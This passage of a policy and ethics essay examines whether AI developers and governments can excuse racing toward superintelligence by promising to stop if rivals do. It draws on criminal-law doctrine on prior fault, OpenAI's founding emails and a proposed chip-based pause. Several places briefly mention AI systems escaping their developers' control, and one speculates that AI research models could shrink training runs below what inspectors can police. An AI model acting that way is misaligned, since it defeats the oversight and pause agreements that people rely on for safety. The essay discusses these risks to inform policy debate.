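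Whether Plan C would help depends heavily on the length of the lead. Alexander uses six months and two months as examples. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He also says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No rival had promised anything in return, so the delay is better evidence of reluctance than a pledge would be. Six weeks is also most of a two-month lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use.

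Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, more than any American lead could provide without a deal with China. If he is right, Plan C might still be better than an unrestrained race, but a company couldn't present it as a way to make superintelligence safe.

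Lifland also describes a milder option. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. A developer that hasn't supported anything like this will find it hard to claim that it had no choice but to continue. It could answer that a pause during negotiations might lose the lead that makes a deal attractive to China. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns a lead of months, while the companies describe the danger as a possible end of humanity.

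### Ukraine or a second militia

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that anyone who thinks they are the good side could justify racing on the same grounds. Alexander replied that he had never suggested that people who try for a bargain and fail should then press the better side to surrender. He offered several analogies. Pace quotes them in full in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) before proposing his own. In all of the analogies, people do something regrettable because somebody worse is doing it, but the analogies differ in whether those people are resisting a threat or adding another of the same kind.

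Alexander says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask a good country that is stuck in a war to surrender, or good people to desert its army. Ukraine's army, for example, protects people by fighting the invader. A laboratory that trains a frontier model can protect people from its rival only by getting to a safe superintelligence first, and in trying to do so it exposes them to the same danger as the rival does. The analogy between the laboratory and the army therefore assumes that Plan C will work.

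His second case is a country that would gladly sign a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons but won't give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. This is closer to the AI race, because the country's arsenal is the same kind of threat as the arsenals it is meant to counter. It adds to the risk of accidental war, but it also gives an enemy who expects retaliation a reason not to attack. A powerful AI of one's own might similarly deter a hostile government from using AI to attack. It wouldn't deter an AI that had escaped its developer's control, and it would be one more AI that could escape.

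Alexander also votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and doesn't want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. In a two-party election, every vote for one side makes the other less likely to win, but two AI companies can both succeed in building something dangerous. The better company may take staff and customers from the worse one, but it also gives the worse one a rival to catch up with. His last example, staying on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it, fits a safety researcher inside a laboratory better than it fits the laboratory itself.

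In Pace's first analogy, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A second group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government before the cartels can, and plans to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The government breaks up the cartels' plot, and Pace asks whether it should reward the second militia or arrest its members too. In another analogy, Badistan is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and take power from Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and races to make the same threat first. Pace again asks whether Thirdistan deserves a reward once Goodistan has foiled Badistan.

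The second militia and Thirdistan both add a threat of the same kind, and aim it at people who weren't threatening anyone. Alexander's examples of a war and an election leave out this feature of the AI race. But Pace makes the verdict too easy by having somebody defeat the first threat before he asks about the second. Alexander is asking what to do while the cartels are still arming and nobody can stop them. In that situation, some Mexicans might back the militia if they thought it was likely to win and to keep its word.

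Pace's third case is closer to Plan C. A social media platform called TwitBook is so addictive that its users are dying, perhaps eventually in numbers close to extinction. Some people build a competitor, FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and plan to make it safe once everyone has joined. Their plan might save lives if nobody could shut TwitBook down and they knew how to fix FaceSpace. If they didn't know how, they would only have built a second deadly platform. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence suggests that the AI companies are closer to the second situation, though they may learn more before they have to act.

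None of Pace's actors has promised to stop if the others do. Suppose the second militia sincerely offers to disband as soon as the cartels do. Its members are easier to forgive than men who want power for its own sake, and a judge might well give them shorter sentences. But the government is no safer while they keep arming, and it would still be right to arrest them.

### People who work there

Employees are accomplices in Lepora and Goodin's sense more clearly than their companies are, because most of them contribute to decisions that other people make. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, after three years working on the initial training of large models there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Antonin, Coxon gave up his shares by leaving two months before they vested. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that his colleagues'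 safety work was sincere. His complaint was that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives the technology Anthropic is building a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and says that everyone who joins should face the possibility that Anthropic itself will be the cause. He doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk at present. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else otherwise will, and that even this justification has bad versions, such as wanting "to be part of the action".

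Carlsmith takes the job at Anthropic anyway, for two reasons. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, by publishing alignment research and pushing for better rules, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks it could be right for him to work there even if Anthropic did more harm than good. An employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so joining a harmful one is normally harmful, but a particular person's work may push the other way. He accepts that this doesn't settle whether such work is permissible, and on that question he relies on a strong intuition about people he knows.

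Kutz would judge Carlsmith more harshly than Lepora and Goodin would. If building the next model is the company's joint project, and Carlsmith intends his work on Claude to be part of it, he participates as surely as Coxon did. Lepora and Goodin could say that Coxon's work was more central to making the models powerful, and that Carlsmith shares less of the company's purpose, but even that is open to dispute. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, reports the argument that a company can't release a model until it is reasonably well behaved, so alignment work on current models speeds the company up. He doesn't think this is a reason to refuse such jobs, because somebody equally talented and less worried would take them. This argument from replaceability is stronger for one engineer among many applicants than for a leading laboratory.

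Carlsmith also answers the suggestion that Anthropic should stop because it would want every company to follow a policy of stopping. He points out that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs as it would have to be for the argument to work. This is a fair reply for a company surrounded by such competitors, but it gives Anthropic no reason to race against those who would stop if it did. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

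Carlsmith faces a smaller version of the same pressure when deciding whether to leave. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone who would be judging Claude's design should own shares that might lose value if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that dropping out of the race could cost shareholders a lot of money. He decided to accept the shares for now, citing his freedom, his family and what he could give to charity, but said he might give them up later. Halberstadt suggests that employees publicly announce their red lines before they start, to make it easier to resign when the company crosses one.

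## Can a company that helped start the race plead that it is trapped in it?

People who join a frontier laboratory today can see what pressures to expect, but the founders have less right to complain of those pressures because they helped create them. If a company says that competition won't let it stop, a critic can answer that nobody made it compete. The critic is accusing the company of prior fault, which means blaming it for helping to create the situation it now uses as an excuse.

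Criminal law has unusually exact rules about prior fault. They are only an analogy here, since no court has applied them to AI development and founding an AI company isn't a crime.

### Getting oneself into it

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that has influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty American states, contains two defences that resemble what AI companies say. Duress excuses a person who gave in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" couldn't have resisted. Choice of evils, often called necessity, justifies breaking the law to avoid a greater harm. The Code limits both defences for people who were reckless about getting into the situation (they knew of the risk and ignored it) or negligent (they should have known of it):

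| | Negligent | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Duress** | Loses the defence to offences that require only negligence | Loses the defence to every offence |
| **Choice of evils** | Loses the defence to offences that require only negligence | Loses the defence to offences that require no more than recklessness |

Under the Code, a man who knowingly takes up with gangsters can't plead duress if they later threaten to kill him unless he wounds someone. This is so even if the charge is deliberate wounding and he never meant anyone to get hurt when he joined them. A camper who recklessly starts a forest fire, and then burns a farmer's field to keep the fire from a town, has a defence to deliberate arson but not to a charge of recklessly destroying the field. A developer's part in starting the race would therefore count more heavily against a claim that it was under irresistible pressure than against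 a claim that it was choosing the lesser evil.

English law is at least as strict about duress. Aytach Hasan, the defendant in the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, was a drug dealer with a reputation for violence who talked of murders he had committed. Hasan said that Sullivan ambushed him outside his home in January 2000 and told him that he and his family would be harmed unless he burgled a house. He said a second man, who claimed to have a gun, then drove him there. The jury rejected his plea of duress, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

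The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the trial judge hadn't asked whether Hasan foresaw that someone might force him to commit that type of crime. The Lords restored it. According to e-lawresources' summary, *R v Hasan*, Lord Bingham held that a man loses the defence if he "voluntarily becomes or remains associated" with criminals when he knows, or ought to know, that they may coerce him. He needn't have foreseen what they would make him do.

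Under that rule, staying can count against a defendant as much as joining. Olivia Brandford, aged 18, carried heroin and crack cocaine for her boyfriend, who had told her that his life depended on it. Over the previous eight months attackers had pepper-sprayed and stabbed him, and someone had murdered his friend. In *R. v Brandford & Ors* (2016), the Court of Appeal found the risk of coercion self-evident, and she had stayed with him. The judges also thought she'd had time to go to the police. But pressure that fails as a defence can still reduce the punishment, and they cut her sentence from 28 months to 21, partly because she was very young and her boyfriend had duped or pressed her into helping.

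AI companies fit these rules badly in some respects. English courts accept only threats of death or serious injury, so a company that feared losing customers couldn't plead duress. Its rivals aren't gangsters either, though this matters less than it might seem. In New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008), Lord Justice Dyson says the test is whether the defendant could have foreseen compulsion by threats of violence, whatever the person making the threats was doing. Hasan, unlike the founder of a laboratory, also put nobody else under pressure by working for the agency.

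Nearly everyone who pleads duress claims that he would have stopped if the threats had stopped. Courts take that willingness for granted and still ask how he came to be under threat. In the same way, a company's pledge to stop if its rivals stop, however sincere, doesn't answer the charge that it was at fault for helping to start the race.

### The fire and the firebreak

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argues that courts and legislatures handle this wrongly. In one example, a man starts a forest fire that threatens a town, as a pretext for burning his enemy's farm to make a firebreak. Once the fire spreads, everybody should want him to burn the farm. If the law denied him a defence, he would have less reason to save the town. The enemy would also be allowed to stop him, and a neighbour who helped burn the same field would be acting rightly while he would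 be committing a crime.

Robinson would let the man keep his defence for burning the farm but punish him for starting the fire. The punishment would depend on what he had in mind when he started it. If he started the fire to destroy the farm, he is guilty of destroying it intentionally. If he merely knew that someone might have to burn the farm, he is guilty of destroying it recklessly. If he was not at fault for the fire, he is not liable.

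Larry Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches much the same conclusion (he is not the Alexander who wrote *Against SURA*). He thinks the theoretical problem disappears once we judge each act at the time of acting. In his example, Alice blows up a dam because she wants to flood Ben's farm. The water will destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm, so she does. She was right to divert it, and she is still to blame for blowing up the dam.

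Alexander disagrees with Robinson about whether results affect blame. For Robinson, the firebreak is one of the harms the man caused by starting the fire. Alexander thinks a person's blame depends on the risks he believed he was creating and his reasons for creating them, not on what happens afterwards. On his view, we could judge the founders of the AI laboratories without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

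Robinson also points out that "at fault in causing the situation" is ambiguous. Suppose the forest fire began with a spark from a camper's defective muffler. The owner may have been careless about the muffler, about the chance of a fire, or about the chance that a fire would threaten a town and force someone to burn a field. Similarly, a founder might foresee that a new laboratory will have competitors without foreseeing that competition will push it to build systems it doesn't know how to control. *Hasan* requires something closer to the first kind of foresight, while Robinson would require the second before blaming the founder for the dangerous systems themselves.

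A founder might reply that his rivals chose to race and should answer for it. Alexander has some sympathy with people who provoke others. If Charles Bronson walks through Central Park pretending to be an easy victim, the muggers who attack him are more to blame than he is, and he may defend himself. But Bronson endangers only himself and the muggers. Iago endangers a third person when he turns Othello against Desdemona, and Alexander thinks Iago would be highly culpable even if Othello never harmed her. An AI race also endangers third parties, but the founders had much better motives than Iago, which reduces their blame on Alexander's account.

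### OpenAI in 2015

Several emails about the founding of OpenAI became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, in which Altman also suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. When Musk later tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of being "a counterweight to Google", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

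The founders knew that the technology might be dangerous. Emails that OpenAI has published show that in November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". The founders also had reason to expect a race. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* notes that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which warns that rival projects may neglect safety to get ahead. The founders also planned to build the technology before Google did, so a race with Google can't have surprised them much. But they could hardly have predicted the scale of the competition, or that two governments would treat it as a matter of national security.

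The founders still had a serious reason to start OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and a single company with no close rival might have gained enormous power. Musk wrote in 2016 that "if they win, it will be really bad news", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" that would collaborate widely and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company.

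The trouble is that a developer with no close rival is also the one that can most easily afford to slow down. By setting out to catch Google, the founders accepted a greater danger of haste in exchange for a smaller danger of monopoly. That may have been a reasonable exchange in 2015, but it didn't remove the worry about concentrated power. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that his own plans for OpenAI could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do better than humans.)

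The founders had other options too. They could have paid for safety research without trying to build the most capable systems, or pressed governments to supervise Google. They could also have written a rule for stopping into the bylaws. The rule Altman described covered releasing dangerous technology, but not building it. In his email of May 2015, he went straight from claiming that it was impossible to stop everyone to claiming that it would be good to beat Google. The email is short and surely not the whole of his thinking, but it already contains the argument his company would need later.

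Musk has the weakest claim to be trapped. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and within months he had announced another laboratory, xAI. Even if he couldn't foresee the race when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he knew about it by then.

### Anthropic and the later entrants

Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, when the race was already under way. Amodei was already part of it, having led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3. He writes in his November essay that well before Anthropic existed he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", so he can't say that he overlooked the danger. But recklessness means taking an unjustifiable risk, and someone who takes a risk because he reasonably expects to lower the total risk isn't reckless, even if he turns out to be wrong. If the founders reasonably expected a careful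 company to make the field safer, they were not at fault for founding Anthropic.

That defence is stronger for the founding than for what followed. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally didn't publish research that would. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. So Anthropic saw that a laboratory could stay a little behind its competitors, and for a time it did. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't in front.

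Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race that Amodei warns about. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic could answer that it needs the money to study frontier models and to have any influence over its rivals. But the sale also creates a new source of pressure, and if Anthropic says in a few years that its shareholders won't let it stop, it will have taken on those shareholders after warning the world that it might need to slow down.

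Companies that entered later still, such as DeepSeek in 2023, did little to start the race, but they could see exactly what they were joining. If prior fault means having caused the pressure, OpenAI is more at fault than they are, but if it means exposing oneself to foreseeable pressure, as in *Hasan*, the late entrants are most at fault. Most of them don't claim to be reluctant, so this hasn't been a problem for them yet.

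### A lost excuse or a second charge

Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, finds that criminal law mostly denies the defence to people who contrived it, while most theorists would grant the defence but punish them for contriving it. The choice between these approaches affects what AI developers should do now and how much blame they deserve.

Robinson's firebreak argument is persuasive about what Anthropic should do now. If the world really is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, that remains true however badly anyone behaved in 2015 or 2021, and it would be perverse to want the company to leave as punishment for having joined. But this assumes that building the next model limits the danger, as a firebreak limits a fire. If it mostly gives rivals another reason to hurry, the company is increasing the danger.

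The two approaches can also assign very different amounts of blame. Suppose a founder was merely careless in 2015 about where competition would lead, and his company now knowingly builds something that might kill a great many people. If his carelessness cancels the excuse, he bears full blame for knowingly building it. If it counts separately, and the pressure on him today is a good excuse, he is to blame only for having been careless. The second result seems fairer for a single early mistake. But a founder who has had ten years to notice the mistake and has repeatedly chosen to go faster, knowing more each time, has committed several faults, so blaming him only for the first seems much too lenient.

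The best argument for cancelling the excuse, and the one Lord Bingham gave, is that doing so discourages people from getting into such situations. It's too late to discourage anyone from founding OpenAI, but people are still starting laboratories, and existing ones are still taking on investors and obligations that will make it harder to stop.

Prior fault may also increase what a company owes others. Alexander thinks that Alice arguably has a duty to rescue the town that a passer-by wouldn't have, because she put it in danger. By the same reasoning, the companies that did most to start the race should work harder to end it than those that joined later, and should be willing to give up more. Alice could save the town alone, but OpenAI probably can't end the race alone, so its duty would be to make a serious attempt. Saying that it would stop if everyone else did is only a small part of that.

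## Do governments have a better claim to the excuse than companies?

The US government could order Google to stop building frontier models or sign a treaty with China, and OpenAI can do neither. Yet people who describe the AI race often put companies and governments in the same position. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it wrote that without a global way to coordinate, both will have to decide about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). If a president says he would stop if China did, is he easier to excuse than a chief executive who says the same?

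### A duty nobody can resign from

A company that stops alone loses money, staff and influence, but its shareholders chose to take that risk. A government that does so may leave its citizens facing a hostile power with better weapons and spies. Those citizens pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection, so their government isn't free to be generous at their expense. In the same way, a trustee may not lend an orphan's savings to a stranger who will probably repay them, even though she may lend him her own.

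A state also has no authority above it to enforce a bargain with other states. Congress could bind every American laboratory, but it can't ask anyone to bind China. Hobbes excused people who keep their weapons because their neighbours do, and that excuse therefore suits states better than companies. He compared sovereigns to gladiators pointing their weapons at one another.

Companies can also leave the AI race. Anthropic, for example, could stop training models and sell safety audits instead. But when a president resigns, the government still has a duty to protect the country, and the next president takes it on.

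The duty to protect citizens supports the excuse less than this argument suggests. A government owes its citizens protection from American AI as well as Chinese AI, and a system that escapes its developers' control is no safer because it was built in the United States. The duty requires a government to compare these dangers, but doesn't determine which is greater. A government can also leave the race without abandoning the duty. Most governments protect their people without having a frontier AI lab, though an American official could fairly reply that many of them rely on American protection.

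Citizens may also disagree with their government about what threatens them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. But people who think AI is moving too fast can still oppose the United States slowing down while China speeds ahead.

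### What a government can do that a company can't

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Access returned after several weeks. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Although these measures restricted the use of finished models and not training, a government that has taken them can hardly claim that it has no power over the AI companies in its own country.

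A company that stops alone leaves all its rivals in the race. If the US government stopped its own companies, only foreign ones would remain, and they might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. They suggest it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. China's unwillingness to stop may be a reason to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, but it doesn't justify letting American companies race each other.

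Governments have also made a pause harder to verify. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. The Fudan University researchers take this as a sign that leading AI research is moving into places outsiders can't see. If officials keep AI work secret, they are partly to blame when nobody can verify what their country is doing.

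A government has the diplomats, inspectors and legislators to attempt a deal to slow AI, while a company can only ask a government to try. Such a deal wouldn't be easy. One expert told CNA, for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But the Americans and the Soviets negotiated those treaties while aiming missiles at each other, and a government that hasn't made a comparable attempt doesn't know that the other side will refuse.

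### People with no vote in either country

Most people endangered by an AI race live outside the United States and China. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe for everyone. If the United States stops alone, that risk falls to 12 per cent because Chinese laboratories would advance more slowly, but the chance of Chinese dominance rises from 10 to 40 per cent. In a case like this, racing can protect Americans from Chinese dominance and still be bad for people in other countries.

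| | Both race | US stops alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of catastrophe** | 20% | 12% |
| **Chance of Chinese dominance** | 10% | 40% |
| **Expected loss to an American who thinks Chinese dominance half as bad as catastrophe** | 20 + 5 = 25 | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| **Expected loss to a Brazilian who doesn't mind which country leads** | 20 | 12 |

Racing would let the American government protect its citizens, but it would nearly double the risk of catastrophe for Brazilians. Many people in Taiwan or Japan would presumably side with the Americans. A government's duty to its own people explains why it may spend its money on them first, but not why it may endanger other people's lives for their sake.

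A defender could compare this to a war of self-defence, in which a country may fight an invader even if the fighting puts its neighbours at some risk. But we would expect that country to try safer ways of stopping the invader first, and to listen to its neighbours. Companies endanger foreigners too, and nobody elected them, while a democratic government at least answers to some of the people it puts at risk.

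### What Washington and Beijing have said

*Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. Neither government seems to have publicly offered anything like a conditional pause.

The Trump administration did not officially support Anthropic's June proposal, according to Fudan University. Two days before Anthropic published it, the White House issued an executive order in which it favored voluntary partnerships with AI companies over mandatory checks before release. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Anthropic was seeking government intervention to protect its own position.

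In September, Trump refused to give up the lead over China after the heads of the American laboratories called for a slower pace (Kahan, *Silicon Valley wants to curb AI. Trump and China refuse to stop*, ynet, 2026). China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed the industry's calls to slow down. At the end of the three-day summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the presidents also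 launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left their technological competition unresolved. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" and that Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is".

An incident channel is worth having because it may stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Officials who use it may also learn to trust each other a little, but neither government has agreed to build any less.

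The American and Chinese governments both have trouble meeting Goodin's condition, that you would do your part if the others did theirs. An American official who says that China would never stop may be right, but his government can't use this as an excuse if it would refuse to slow down even if China stopped. The same is true of a Chinese official who says this about the United States. Either country's leader may be more willing to stop than he admits, perhaps because he is holding out for better terms. On the public record, though, a company that has sincerely offered to stop if its rivals do has a better claim to the excuse than either government.

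Chinese researchers have been no keener to slow down. In International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026), Chinese experts reject the American calls because "development is paramount", and favour targeted safeguards instead. The Fudan University analysis, which comes from a university centre and is not a government statement, argues that state priorities increasingly set the pace of research, that no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily, and that an initiative relying on companies alone may become a rhetorical tool in the competition between states.

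If that's right, much of the responsibility for the race moves from companies to governments. But the argument depends on treating the unwillingness of states as a fixed fact, when it is a choice that officials make. Estlund's objection applies here: people aren't entitled to take their own bad conduct as given when working out what they ought to do. There is also a practical problem, because an American who reads that no state will restrain itself has one more reason to think that China won't, and a Chinese reader can draw the same conclusion about the United States from Sacks.

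The Fudan researchers also object on technical grounds that AI is harder to inspect than missile silos, because a company can train it secretly in a private data centre and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. They add that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI, and that new models appear every few months or weeks, faster than diplomats could finish a treaty.

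### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, published a report that answers part of this objection. In *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026), who had been sceptical about a pause, quotes the report's main claims.

The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect cheating reasonably soon. Players in an assurance game have roughly these preferences. The group concludes that such leaders could sustain a pause for at least a decade.

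Their proposal relies on the difference between training a model and running a finished one (inference). Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would phase out most or all of the existing ones over time. Inference-only chips would replace them. These would run approved models quickly and cheaply but be of no practical use for training new frontier models. Because this limit is built into the chips, it would still apply if a government seized a data centre full of them.

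The group gives two reasons for thinking this could work. The first is that very few companies can make the chips. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a lithography machine that high-end chips require. The second is that even an advanced country would probably need more than ten years to copy this supply chain, about as long as the pause would last.

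Cheating would also have to be on a huge scale to matter. Nobody can reliably catch a person training a small model on one computer, but the group estimates that advancing the frontier would take a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity for months or years. So the start-ups that worry the Fudan researchers are a much smaller problem, because they don't have the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had already said that inspectors could verify the amount, use and rough location of computing power now or in the near future.

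If the group is right, no government can claim that a pause is impossible to verify. A government could still say that nobody has built the necessary tools, but then it has to explain why it isn't building them. It could also say that the other side doesn't want a pause, but it needs to propose one to find out. Companies lose less of their excuse, because they can't close TSMC's production lines. A company that cites verification as the obstacle should at least support the plan or say what is wrong with it.

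It could be wrong for several reasons. The group makes an exception for "an unforeseen methodological breakthrough", and ten years is a long time to go without one. *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper announced in *Is a pause enforceable?*, considers whether every such policy has a breakdown point at which training runs become too small to police. Models that do AI research could presumably run on inference-only chips and look for ways to shrink training runs to that point.

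Existing models may be dangerous as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor how people run them, even on small clusters of chips. This would strengthen the entrepreneur Max Hodak's complaint that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (reported by Constantin in *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). Inspecting a few factories and giant data centres falls far short of such a state, but inspecting every small cluster might not.

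A pause can also become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a hypothetical pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. If both sides comply but keep adding chips, a cheater could reach the frontier at which development was frozen more quickly each year, so the other side would have less time to react and need stricter monitoring. A hardwired pause would avoid much of this problem by ending the production of training chips, provided that nobody learns to train AI on the chips made instead.

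Delaying a pause could also make it harmful. In a scenario modelled in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the outset adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the overall risk. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but if a government waits until it is sure its rival will stop too, a pause may no longer help.

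The group also assumes the willingness that was missing in September. The Institute for Progress estimates China's output of AI chips at only 1–2 per cent of US production in 2026, so Chinese leaders might see a halt to chip-making as a way of keeping them behind. Retiring the chips that Americans already own would be fairer to China than a simple freeze, but the United States would lose its biggest advantage. Taiwan and the Netherlands would probably also have to agree, since TSMC and ASML are based there. Neither country is racing to build frontier models, so their governments can't claim that a rival keeps them from stopping, though both would find it hard to act against American wishes.

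## Do experiments show that such excuses change conduct or blame?

A chief executive who believes he would stop if his rivals did may find it easier to carry on, and people who hear him say so may forgive him more readily. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on such excuses, though the ones described here involved students and online volunteers, not people who build AI.

### Good character as a licence

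Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people to allow themselves worse conduct once they have shown good character or plan to show it. Research on it began with Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), which surveyed 202 Princeton undergraduates. One group judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements with "most" changed to "some", which made them harder to reject, and a third group skipped this step. Everyone then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building contractors, and said whether the job suited one sex better.

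On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men, the students who had rejected the "most" statements averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the "some" group and 4.5 for the third group. The whole difference came from the male students. Reading the statements without judging them had no effect on the answers of another 39 men, so rejecting sexism apparently made the others more willing to favour a man.

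In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied only whether that applicant was a white man, a white woman or a black man. Students whose best applicant was a woman or a black man were afterwards more inclined than the others to say that a man suited the cement job, or that a white officer suited a racist police force (4.8 against 4.4).

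The third experiment, with 30 students, found much the same shift even when a different experimenter who didn't know the first choice collected the second answer. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials protect people from what others might think and also partly reassure them about themselves.

Choosing the best candidate takes very little virtue, and Monin and Miller remark that people treat "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as proof of far more. A conditional pledge also takes little virtue. On their account, credentials remove a discomfort that was holding the person back, rather than making anyone keener to do the dubious thing. A pledge would therefore make a difference only to a developer that wanted to keep building and felt uneasy about it, which is roughly how several AI companies describe themselves.

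### Good deeds that haven't happened yet

A developer that says it would stop if its rivals stopped has not yet done anything good. Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, tested whether merely expecting to do good leads people to behave worse. Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of their four studies, which involved 94 undergraduates, none of them black. Cascio and Plant asked some of the students whether they would give blood if there were a blood drive in the next few weeks. The 25 who said yes then expressed significantly more prejudice on a questionnaire about black people than the 29 who had answered a question with no moral content or the 27 who had answered no question.

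Students were chosen at random to be asked about giving blood, but only those who agreed counted as the "moral" group. People who agree to give blood may differ from others in many ways, and with 25 of them, such differences are hard to rule out.

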